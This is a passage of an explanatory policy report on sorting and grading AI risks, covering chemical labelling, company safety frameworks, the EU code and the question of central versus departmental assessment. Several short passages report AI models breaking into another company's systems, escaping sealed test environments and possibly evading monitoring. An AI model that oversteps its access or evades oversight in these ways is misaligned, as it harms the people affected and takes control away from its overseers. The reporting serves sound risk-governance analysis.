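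Firms can legitimately change a product to reach a lighter category. For example, a firm that removes a feature for scoring job applicants' personalities may pay less to comply because its product is less dangerous. Regulators should object when a product moves to a lighter category but remains just as dangerous. They can make such moves harder by defining categories by what a system does to people rather than by details that are easy to change, such as who presses the final button. They can also require firms to report changes of category, and then check a sample of those changes themselves.

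Reducing the difference in cost between neighbouring categories also discourages cosmetic redesigns. If strict duties cost €400,000, lighter duties cost nothing and a cosmetic redesign costs €50,000, a firm saves €350,000 by redesigning. If the lighter category also required €370,000 of testing and records, the firm would lose €20,000 by redesigning. But that would impose heavy costs on products that really are low-risk, so a government should do this only with duties that are useful for both categories.

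### Do levels have the same faults?

Risk levels avoid one kind of overlap, because a hazard can have only one place on an ordered scale. But an assessor still has to decide which of the hazard's harms to grade. A power cut that injures three people and costs businesses millions might be medium for injuries and high for financial loss.

A scale can also hide gaps. Everything must fall somewhere between the bottom and the top, so a hazard that nobody has assessed can end up at the bottom by default, as with the AI Act's "minimal risk" systems. An "other" category at least shows that somebody was unsure. Scales need an equivalent, such as "not yet assessed".

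An assessor who confuses fraud with discrimination may send the case to the wrong office. Disagreements about levels can be less serious, because "medium" is closer to "high" than "low" is. Weighted kappa therefore gives partial credit for near misses. But a near miss can still have serious consequences if a legal duty begins at the line between the two levels.

Splitting or merging categories also affects their risk levels. Suppose officials rate three air pollutants high, low and low, then merge them into one category. If the category takes the highest of the three ratings, it is high. If it takes their average, with high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, it scores 1.7, which rounds to medium. Konisky tried both rules on the 39 health rankings. On one measure, outdoor air pollution ranked second using the highest rating and fourth using the average.

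Cut-offs between levels can also reverse a ranking, as in the risk matrices that Cox criticised. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* gives an example without a matrix, in which one biological agent scores 3, 3 and 6 on three properties and another scores 4, 4 and 4. If 3 and 4 count as medium and 6 as high, the first agent looks more dangerous, but the product of its scores is 54, which is lower than the second agent's 64.

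A numerical cut-off can be especially easy for firms to exploit. Yew and colleagues cite research that criticises the AI Act's use of computing power to classify general-purpose models, because developers can manipulate that measure. A developer can plan a training run to finish just below a limit and release a model almost as capable as one just above it. A firm selling software that ranks job applicants would find it harder to show that its product falls just outside the recruitment category. Regulators can use several measures together, or keep the power to move a model to a higher level if it performs better in tests than expected for its computing power.

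## Can hazards be sorted by type first and graded second?

Hazards can be sorted by type first and graded second. A regulator can give each type its own scale and thresholds, and never add the grades together. Officials then know both what may go wrong and how serious it is compared with other hazards of that type. They don't have to decide how many pounds equal one injury, as a single total would require. Chemical regulators have worked this way for more than twenty years, and some leading AI companies now do something similar for their most capable models. But grades with the same name can mean different things in different categories, and somebody still has to compare the categories when money is short.

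### How chemical labels work

In 2003 the United Nations published the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) so that a drum of solvent could carry the same warnings in every country. It covers nearly thirty types of hazard, such as catching fire, poisoning people and harming aquatic life. The GHS calls these types "classes" and the grades within each one "categories", so a GHS "category" is really a level. Category 1 is the most serious.

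Each class has its own test. For flammable liquids, the main measure is the flash point, the lowest temperature at which the vapour can ignite. For poisons, it is the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

| Grade | Flammable liquid | Poison, if swallowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Flash point below 23°C, boils at 35°C or below | 5 mg/kg or less |
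| 2 | Flash point below 23°C, boils above 35°C | Over 5, up to 50 |
| 3 | Flash point from 23°C to 60°C | Over 50, up to 300 |
| 4 | Flash point above 60°C, up to 93°C | Over 300, up to 2,000 |
| 5 | No such grade | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 |

Ethanol and methanol are both grade 2 for flammability, so a warehouse should take the same fire precautions with each. But the EU's official list also puts methanol at grade 3 for poisoning, while ethanol has no official poisoning grade. Averaging methanol's two grades would not help a fire officer, who needs the flammability grade, or a doctor, who needs the poisoning grade.

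The GHS allows arithmetic within a class. To grade a poisonous mixture, a manufacturer divides each ingredient's percentage by its toxic dose, adds the results, and divides 100 by the sum. If a cleaning fluid contains 10% of an ingredient with a toxic dose of 100 mg/kg, and the rest is harmless, the sum is 10/100 = 0.1 and the mixture's toxic dose is 1,000 mg/kg. This makes the fluid grade 4, although the ingredient alone is grade 3. The method works because the toxic doses are all in the same unit. The GHS has no formula for combining hazards from different classes, such as toxicity and flammability.

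Even in this system, grades in different classes don't measure the same thing. The grades for cancer depend on how strong the evidence is, not on how many cancers a substance causes. A chemical that is known to cause a few cancers therefore gets a more serious grade than one that may cause many.

### OpenAI's three scales

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a company policy rather than a law, sorts the AI capabilities it tracks into three types, then sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical when it could create an unprecedented kind of danger. The framework covers only capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

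| Type | High | Duties at High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | The same, plus safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself in large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
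| Self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Security controls | Fully automates AI research |

For all three types, reaching the Critical level means OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Suppose a new model is Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and below High for self-improvement. If OpenAI scored these 2, 1 and 0 and took the average, the model would be rated High and work on it could continue. With separate scales, the cyber result alone would halt development. A rule that used only the highest grade would also halt it. But if the highest grade were High, staff couldn't tell from that grade alone whether to block questions about pathogens or protect the company's own computers from the model.

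OpenAI's first framework also had Low and Medium levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the revision, describes their removal as a loss because they helped people think about how dangerous a model was on a scale from 0.0 to 4.0. The lower levels could give earlier warning, but the decimals suggest a precision that an ordinal scale doesn't have.

### What happened when Astra neared a threshold

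OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It had rated earlier models no higher than High for cybersecurity.

OpenAI tightened security around Astra, began monitoring all uses in which it acts on its own, and paused any internal work with it that did not meet the new requirements, but did not announce a complete halt. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, some of Astra's training and testing already met the new requirements, while much of the other work was still paused. OpenAI had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

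Whether this followed the framework is debatable. The framework requires a halt when a model is Critical, and OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be. OpenAI could also argue that it had specified new controls and stopped whatever did not meet them. But a company that can't rule out a danger has the most reason to be careful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a similar document from a rival company, explicitly required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

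OpenAI gave a second reason for its changes besides the threshold. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is now rewriting the framework because most of it dates from 2023 and models are reaching thresholds that were hypothetical then.

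### Anthropic's move away from a single ladder

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started with something closer to a single scale. Its first policy, in September 2023, assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reached the same level, ASL-3, whether it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed some ability to act autonomously, although these are very different dangers.

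By May 2025 the levels described sets of safeguards, and each type of danger had its own thresholds. A model that could help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed ASL-3 protection against both misuse and theft. A model that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher needed ASL-3 protection only against theft, along with a written case that any risks from misaligned goals were acceptable. Cyberattacks had no threshold, but Anthropic promised to keep assessing them because it was not yet clear where one should lie or what safeguards it should require.

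Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and automated research. The policy no longer uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to set requirements, although "ASL-3" is still the name of a set of protections. Anthropic explains that it can't say far in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, and admits that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

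Cyberattacks still have no threshold of their own, so Anthropic handled the cyber risks of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, differently from the model's biological risks.

For biology, Anthropic had to decide whether the model crossed CB-2, the policy's threshold for new weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. In one of the two tasks, 13 of 16 participants thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility,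 and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

Mowshowitz agrees with that judgement but asks what result would have changed it. Without a number fixed beforehand, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to the threshold. The wording of a threshold matters too. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that an earlier model, Mythos 5, was below CB-2, but thought that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The 2025 policy had set its upper threshold at substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Mythos 5 might have crossed that threshold, although it did not cross the one that replaced it.

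Anthropic had no such threshold for cyber, but it still restricted the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The public still had some protection without a cyber threshold, but the decision was left to Anthropic's discretion. An outsider can ask whether Anthropic applied CB-2 correctly, but has no similar test for its cyber decisions.

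In biology, too, Anthropic sometimes adds protections before a model crosses a threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that it added protections against new weapons for Mythos 5 even though it judged the model to be below CB-2. The article proposes intermediate levels so that outsiders can follow decisions made between two thresholds. These would help most where the gap is wide, as it is between a novice copying a known weapon and a team designing a new one.

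### The European and Chinese versions

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, helps companies meet their duties under the AI Act for models with "systemic risk". It names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A company that signs the code must define its own tiers for each risk, based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It must then decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The code gives no formula for the overall decision, so the company must use its judgement.

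The three frameworks cover different hazards.

| Hazard | OpenAI (2025) | Anthropic (2026) | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under study, no threshold | No threshold | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds | No threshold | Named |
| Loss of control | Related abilities under study | One threshold | Named |
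| Automated AI research | Two thresholds | One threshold | Not named separately |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Named |

A type of hazard can disappear from a company's list because it is hard to grade, as manipulation shows. One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a capability is that the company can measure it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it did not yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it. These are good reasons not to invent a threshold, but leaving the hazard out can make the risk look low. The EU code avoids this by naming the risk first and then requiring the company to define the tiers.

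China officially calls its approach *fenlei fenji*, which means "classify and grade". The government's 2023 interim measures on generative AI call for this kind of supervision and require the responsible ministries to write rules for their own fields. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, sorts risks into those from the technology itself, those from its use, and wider effects on society. It bases grades on how capable a system is and on where and how widely people use it.

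These factors are the same for every type of risk. China's framework therefore sorts and grades risks but, unlike the GHS, does not give each type its own scale. A widely used chatbot and a power grid controller could get the same grade for different reasons, the chatbot because it has many users and the controller because of where it is used.

### Australia's five levels for eight kinds of harm

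The companies' thresholds cover catastrophes, but the same design can work for everyday government software. Australia's *Risk consequence guidance table* helps officials rate the possible consequences of an AI project as insignificant, minor, moderate, major or severe. It describes each level separately for eight kinds of harm, including unfair discrimination, loss of privacy, poorer access to services and damage to public confidence in government.

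An agency assessing the benefits screener would rate discrimination as minor if it affected a small number of people and major if it caused tangible harm to several communities. For privacy, it would instead consider how much sensitive information might leak and how many people that would affect. A minister could then see that the project was rated major for discrimination and minor for privacy, and send help accordingly.

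The descriptions are much vaguer than those in the GHS. They use phrases such as "a modest number of users", and two officials could easily disagree about whether 5,000 claimants is a modest number. The agency could reduce such disagreements by adding figures for each service.

The kinds of harm also overlap, so officials should not rank projects by counting their "major" ratings. A project that could leak health records might be rated "major" for privacy, data security and public confidence, all for a single leak, and a count would rank it above a project rated "major" only for serious discrimination.

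One row of the table covers harm to individuals, businesses and the environment together. Officials still have to compare injuries, lost profits and polluted rivers on the same five levels within that row, even though the table avoids a single scale across all rows.

### Does "High" mean the same thing everywhere?

Categories that share severity labels can look comparable even when nobody has matched their levels. In the Australian table, "severe" damage to public confidence can include a minister losing trust in an agency, which few people would consider as bad as "severe" harm to the environment, defined as irreversible damage to ecosystems.

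OpenAI's grades have somewhat more in common because they all relate to the same definition of severe harm. But a model rated High for biology could help terrorists directly, whereas one rated High for self-improvement mainly makes OpenAI's researchers more productive. OpenAI treats a High grade for self-improvement as an early warning to invest in safety and security. It therefore attaches different duties to the two grades, which is not a problem as long as nobody treats them as equal.

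OpenAI's definition of severe harm only sets the point at which the company starts to give harms special attention. Both 2,000 deaths and $200 billion of damage would qualify, but they need not be equally bad, so the definition doesn't equate one death with $100 million of damage.

Comparing grades across companies is harder. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's CB-2 requires a model that can replace a leading expert. A model that made experts much more effective but could not replace them might be Critical at OpenAI and below CB-2 at Anthropic. OpenAI would have to halt development, while Anthropic's policy would not yet require the stronger protections. A regulator that received only the two companies' grades could easily conclude that Anthropic's model was safer.

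Regulators can limit this confusion by giving the grades in each category different names, or by always printing the category next to the grade. The GHS also uses the same two label words, "Danger" and "Warning", across hazard types. Workers can use these words to judge how much care to take, but nobody uses them to calculate whether a fire is worse than a poisoning.

### Hazards that make each other worse

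Separate scales work best when hazards are independent, but some hazards make others worse. OpenAI warns that a model with strong cyber skills that can also work for long periods without direction might get past the company's monitoring, which would weaken the company's control over every other risk. Anthropic similarly worries that automated research could make all the other dangers develop faster.

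A risk calculated by multiplying factors can grow even when one factor improves. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 was better than its predecessor at finding software flaws and less inclined to break out of sealed test environments. To use invented figures, suppose a model tries to break out in 1 of every 1,000 runs and succeeds in 10% of its attempts, so it escapes once in 10,000 runs. If its successor tries half as often but succeeds 30% of the time, escapes rise by half, to 1.5 in 10,000 runs. An assessor who graded only how often each model tries to escape would record an improvement.

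The usual remedy is a special rule for a known combination. EU law, for example, requires household bleach to carry a warning against using it with other products, because bleach can release chlorine gas when mixed with an acid. OpenAI has a similar rule. If a model can act alone long enough to carry out something like a cyberattack and is also rated High or Critical in any tracked category, the company must write a report on its safeguards against misalignment.

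Regulators can't write a rule for every combination of hazards. Three types of hazard form three pairs, but the eight in the Australian table form 28, and some dangers need three conditions at once. Regulators would do better to write rules for combinations with a known mechanism, and to ask assessors of each hazard which other abilities would make it worse.

### Who compares the categories?

Safeguards for different hazards often need the same staff and computers. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company that spends $10 million running a model under this system would therefore spend roughly another $2 million on monitoring, and it could not use that money to keep the model from helping with pathogens.

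Inside OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. The EU code also requires companies to assign responsibility. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published by DG CNECT, the European Commission's technology department, lists four roles that a company must fill: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. The company must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money and computing power. But if the owners of the cyber and biological risks both need the same ten engineers, someone above them has to decide who gets them.

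Thresholds can make that choice smaller. A government with £10 million for AI safety could first pay for the safeguards that each category's thresholds require. If those safeguards cost £7 million, it has to compare unlike harms only when spending the remaining £3 million. If they cost £12 million, it can't meet every threshold, and someone has to decide which type of harm to guard against less than the rules require.

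## Should one office or many departments assess AI risk?

Most governments need both a central office and departments to assess AI risk. Departments know how hospitals, banks and power grids work, so they are the best judges of the AI used there. A central team makes better use of scarce technical staff, can test a general-purpose model once for all departments, and can handle hazards that belong to none of them. Britain, the EU and the US all divide the work roughly this way, but they give their central bodies very different powers.

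### Knowledge, staff and duplicated work

When departments assess their own AI systems, they can draw on their knowledge of the sector. A welfare official who checks the benefits screener knows that seasonal workers have irregular incomes, which can lead a program to flag them wrongly as fraudsters. A central AI team might not think to test for that. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a plan from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), points out that using a chatbot to summarise a long article presents very different risks from using the same technology to give medical advice.

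Few people can test an advanced model, and spreading them across departments can leave every department with too few. Suppose a government can hire 20 of these specialists, and a thorough test needs five of them for a month. If the government gives two to each of ten departments, no department can run the test alone. One office with all 20 could run four tests at once.

A central office can also keep departments from repeating each other's work. Suppose ten departments use the same model, and each spends 200 hours testing the model and 50 hours testing its own use of it, or 2,500 hours in total. If one office tests the model and shares the results, the total falls to 700 hours. The real saving would be smaller, because each department would also have to check that the shared results apply to its own use.

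Companies face duplication too. DSIT describes a fictional insurer that delays a new AI product because it can't work out what the existing patchwork of rules requires. The plan proposes joint guidance from the data protection, equality and finance regulators, so the insurer wouldn't have to reconcile three sets of advice.

Separate assessors can also treat similar cases differently. Some variation is appropriate, and DSIT expected and encouraged it, because an error rate that is harmless in a film recommender could be deadly in cancer screening. But two US immigration agencies read the definition of high-impact AI in opposite ways without any such reason to differ.

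Hazards that cross sectors are the hardest for departments to handle alone. Britain used to keep roads safe partly by licensing human drivers, which doesn't work when software does the driving. DSIT cites self-driving cars as a problem that regulators could not solve by themselves, because parts of it fell outside every regulator's remit.

### How the choice depends on sorting

A government that sorts hazards by field of use can assign most types to an existing department. Sorting by cause makes this harder. Voice-clone fraud and engineered pathogens are both malicious uses, but no department deals with malicious use in general. Sorting by kind of harm works better for some types than others, since an equality regulator could take discrimination, but dozens of bodies deal with injuries.

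Someone has to apply a single severity scale uniformly. Suppose the welfare department rates 30 of its 100 AI systems "high" and the energy department rates 10 of its 100 "high". The welfare department may have more dangerous systems, or it may use a looser standard for "high". If higher ratings bring more funding, both departments also have a reason to rate their systems higher.

A central office could find out why the welfare and energy departments' risk ratings differ by asking both to grade the same 20 cases. If welfare rated 12 of them high and energy rated 4, much of the gap would come from their standards. The office could then tighten the definitions or regrade the systems itself. But a central office makes ratings consistent only by applying its own value judgements everywhere.

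If each type of hazard has its own scale, departments can do most of the grading. The central office then has to compare different types of hazard only when it divides up money or staff.

### Two assessors, two rules

The rule for combining assessors' findings matters more than the number of assessors. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of arranging people who screen projects and sometimes make mistakes. In a "polyarchy", a project goes ahead if either of two firms accepts it. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if a lower bureau and then a higher bureau accept it. If the screeners are equally good in both, the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

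The same reasoning applies to AI systems awaiting release. Suppose each of two assessors independently flags a dangerous system with probability 0.8 and a safe one with probability 0.1. If a flag from either assessor is enough to stop a system, a dangerous one gets through only when both miss it, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the pair stops 96% of dangerous systems. A safe system gets through with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the pair also stops 19% of safe ones. If both must flag a system to stop it, the pair stops 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of dangerous systems and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of safe ones.

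If 20 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, stopping a system on one flag rather than two catches about 6 more dangerous systems and blocks about 176 more safe ones. The one-flag rule is therefore worth having if letting a dangerous system through does more than about 28 times as much damage as blocking a safe one. That is plausible for a grid controller but not for a program that sorts office mail.

Dividing risk assessment among several departments can make a government stricter or more lenient, depending on whether each department can block a system. Sah and Stiglitz show that a polyarchy whose members can each veto a project gives the same results as a hierarchy in which both bureaus must accept it. Two independent regulators who can each block a system are therefore as strict as a central office with two stages of approval. But if a company refused by one regulator can simply apply to the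 other, the pair stops only 64% of dangerous systems, fewer than a single assessor would.

When an outside body must approve an AI system, the EU's AI Act guards against companies applying to several bodies until one approves it. The company has to declare that it hasn't applied to another body, and a body that refuses approval must inform the others.

Assessors may also be less strict when someone else will recheck their decisions. Sah and Stiglitz found that this can be reasonable. But if two assessors rely on each other so much that each catches only 55% of dangerous systems, together they catch about 80%, no more than one careful assessor would.

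By contrast, a screener should be stricter when one approval is enough, because some applicants will already have failed elsewhere. In the example of 1,000 systems, the first assessor flags 16 dangerous systems and 98 safe ones. If all 114 go to a second assessor, 14% of them are dangerous, compared with 2% of the original group.

These adjustments can change which arrangement is better. With fixed standards, Sah and Stiglitz found that a worse mix of projects favours requiring both approvals. In an example where the screeners chose their own standards, a worse mix favoured the polyarchy, where one approval is enough. A government should therefore check how its assessors behave before relying on the simple calculation.

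The calculation also assumes the two assessors make mistakes independently. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, the chance that both miss a dangerous system is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. Each cell in the table gives the share of dangerous systems stopped, then the share of safe systems stopped.

| Correlation of errors | Stop if either flags | Stop only if both flag |
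| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 96%, 19% | 64%, 1% |
| 0.5 | 88%, 14.5% | 72%, 5.5% |
| 1 | 80%, 10% | 80%, 10% |

If two assessors' results are perfectly correlated, the second assessor adds nothing. Two departments' results will be close to perfectly correlated if they use the same test or trust the same documents from the developer. A central team that gives every department the same test therefore saves work but makes a second opinion less valuable. For the most dangerous systems, it is worth paying a second assessor to use a different method.

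### Capture and large mistakes

Regulators can come to favour the industry they oversee, a problem known as capture. Sector regulators are exposed to it because they deal with the same firms for years and depend on them for information. The US Minerals Management Service both regulated offshore drilling and collected revenue from it, and the government broke up the agency after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010.

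A single AI agency would deal with a handful of large AI developers, who would need to win over only that office. Developers may have less influence over sector regulators, which mostly oversee the banks and hospitals that use AI. But having several assessors protects the public only if each can block a system on its own. Suppose a company captures one of two assessors, which then flags nothing. The other still stops 80% of dangerous systems if one flag is enough to block a system, but none if both must flag it.

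An honest assessor can also make a serious mistake, and centralisation increases the damage. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) found that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people choose them. The same should hold for methods of assessing AI. Suppose any assessor has a 10% chance of using a badly flawed method in a given year. With one central office, the whole government relies on a flawed method about one year in ten. With ten departments of equal size, at least one uses a flawed method in about two years out of three, but more than three do so in only about one year in a hundred.

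On average, the same share of systems gets a bad assessment whether one office or many departments do the work. Spreading the work across departments is safer if the government could recover from several small failures but not from one large one. But with a central office, one correction fixes the problem everywhere.

### Britain's central risk team

Britain spread AI risk assessment across its regulators, with a central team to look for gaps. DSIT's 2023 plan ruled out a new AI regulator and gave existing regulators five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, to apply in their own fields. Businesses and others had asked for more central coordination, so the plan also promised a "cross-economy, society-wide AI risk register". The team that kept it would rank known risks, look for new ones and help clarify who was responsible when regulators' remits overlapped.

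DSIT set up the team, the Central AI Risk Function, in autumn 2023 and started the register the same year. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's response to its consultation, added £10 million for regulators' AI skills, a steering committee of officials and regulators, and a plan to consult selected groups on the register.

The government also promised to publish the register. In early 2024 a member of Parliament asked how many risks it contained. The government gave no number but said publication would begin that spring, according to the reply reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament. Ministers became vaguer after the change of government in July. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that Lord Vallance wrote in December 2024 that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks.

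The register was still in use in February 2026. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis says it covers national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Neither Vallance nor Jarvis mentioned a published version. Without one, companies and researchers can't point out missing hazards or challenge the ranking.

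The central team could record a risk but often couldn't make anyone reduce it. In a February 2024 reply published by Parallel Parliament, a minister was responding to a question about whether there was a deadline for acting on a risk once it was in the register. The minister said that the right plan depended on the risk and that DSIT was often not the lead department. The register also relies partly on voluntary reporting. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to log their AI risks and share them with the central team, so a department that doesn't report a faulty program could leave a gap in the register.

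In July 2026 the UK government broke up DSIT. Its announcement, *Machinery of Government changes*, moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The announcement did not mention the risk team or the register. Telecoms and online safety went to the culture department, so a phone scam that uses a cloned voice now concerns at least two departments as well as the police. The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the break-up because DSIT had brought related policy areas together.

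The centre has since gained political power. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Ministers on such a committee can settle disputes between departments that a team of officials could only report. The committee is meant both to "unlock the opportunities" of AI and to manage it safely (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). These aims can conflict, so its members need risk assessments from people who are not also responsible for promoting AI.

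The AI Security Institute already supplies some of these and briefed Burnham on the growing risks before the announcement. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the institute's findings would inform the sector regulators.

The government's response to a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions shows how a department and the centre can share the work. Burnham thought the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI. The department, which knows its own systems best, is to run an expert-led review of what went wrong, while the country's most senior civil servant commissions a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. Only the centre can check whether other departments have the same weakness.

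### The EU and the US

In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. National authorities in the 27 member states supervise most AI systems, and financial regulators keep responsibility for many of those used by banks and insurers.

If a French firm builds an interviewing chatbot on an American company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a French authority supervises the chatbot. If the authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to get that information. When one company builds both the model and the system, the AI Office can supervise both.

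National authorities can reach different conclusions about the same product. If authorities in all 27 EU countries independently assessed a safe system, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly flagging it, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 94%. In practice they won't all examine every system, but a company selling across Europe still risks being blocked by one mistaken authority. The AI Act therefore usually gives other countries and the Commission three months to object when a national authority restricts a system. If anyone objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction is justified. If nobody does, the restriction stands and the other countries must restrict the system too.

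In the US, each federal agency assesses its own AI systems under OMB's rules. Under a similar arrangement in 2024, separate assessors followed central guidance to produce seventeen assessments of AI risks to infrastructure.

Power over private companies is even more scattered. The Center for American Progress' *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* surveys agencies' existing legal powers, with separate chapters for the Labor Department, the Education Department, housing regulators and financial regulators. Testing advanced models before release is more centralised. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a Commerce Department institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do this with their new models. A sector regulator would struggle to do the same because a new model may not yet be used in any particular sector.

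### Engler's case for distributed regulation

Alex Engler, an AI policy researcher, wants US sector regulators to keep the lead but have stronger powers. Engler (2023), in *Proposing the CASC*, argues that programs for hiring, estimating healthcare costs and valuing property have too little in common for one set of standards. The proposal would create a legal label, the Critical Algorithmic System Classification, which an agency could apply to a type of program that meets three conditions:

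- it could harm people's access to health care, economic opportunity or essential services;
- it affects very many people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, or a large share of a particular group, such as teachers;
- it is used in a field that Congress has already put under the agency's authority.

The agency could demand data, code and documents from companies to find out whether a type of program qualifies. It would then set binding standards through the normal federal rulemaking process. The standards could cover matters such as accuracy, discrimination and disclosure, and would apply to firms that sell the programs and firms that use them.

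Engler objects to a single AI regulator mainly because it would create two systems of supervision for the same decisions. A customer refused a mortgage by a loan officer would complain to a banking regulator, but a customer refused by a program would complain to the AI regulator, even if the reason was the same. As more decisions moved to software, the new agency would take over more of the older regulators' work. Many decisions also involve both a person and a program, so the two regulators would have to argue about which of them was responsible.

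Engler acknowledges that making a federal rule can take years, so the plan's rules would lag behind new products. Most of the AI experts Engler consulted did not think the plan was the best solution, and Engler agrees. Engler would prefer Congress to update each civil rights and consumer protection law, but doubts that it will. Engler suggests adding a few rights that apply to every program, such as protection from discrimination, and letting people sue when those rights are violated.

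The plan works well for the benefits screener, which has an obvious regulator, but a general-purpose model that helps a novice make a pathogen doesn't meet the first condition or fall within any one agency's field. The plan also needs a central body, at least for such models.

### The case for a single agency

Supporters of a new agency argue that existing agencies have the wrong tools. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* accepts that existing laws apply to AI but points out that lawmakers wrote them for an industrial economy. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has a main statute that dates from 1914. A law's age is weak evidence by itself that the law is inadequate, since a broad ban on deceiving customers covers a cloned voice as well as a false advertisement. The argument for a new agency is stronger when a regulator has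 no power to inspect a model before it causes harm.

The AI Now Institute's *What does the FDA do* considers the US Food and Drug Administration as a possible model for regulating AI. Few AI systems in the US go through a standard evaluation before companies sell them. Regulators usually act after harm has occurred, often because of a news story, a whistleblower or an outside researcher. This leaves the hardest work to people with few resources, and victims whose cases attract little attention may get no remedy. The FDA also builds up information and expertise better than scattered investigations do.

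This is a good argument for checking some systems before release, but sector regulators could do that too. The FDA is a sector regulator, and its staff can judge a heart drug partly because they specialise in medicine. An agency for all AI would have to judge cancer scanners, exam marking and grid controllers. The AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* stresses that AI risks depend closely on where people use a system. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* calls regulating AI in all its uses an "impossible task".

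The case for a single agency is much stronger for general-purpose models. Few companies make the most advanced ones, testing them takes rare skills, and a flaw in one model can affect every sector at once. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology came close to this view in 2024. It kept sector regulators in charge of how AI is used but argued for binding duties on the few companies developing the most capable models.

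### Mixed designs

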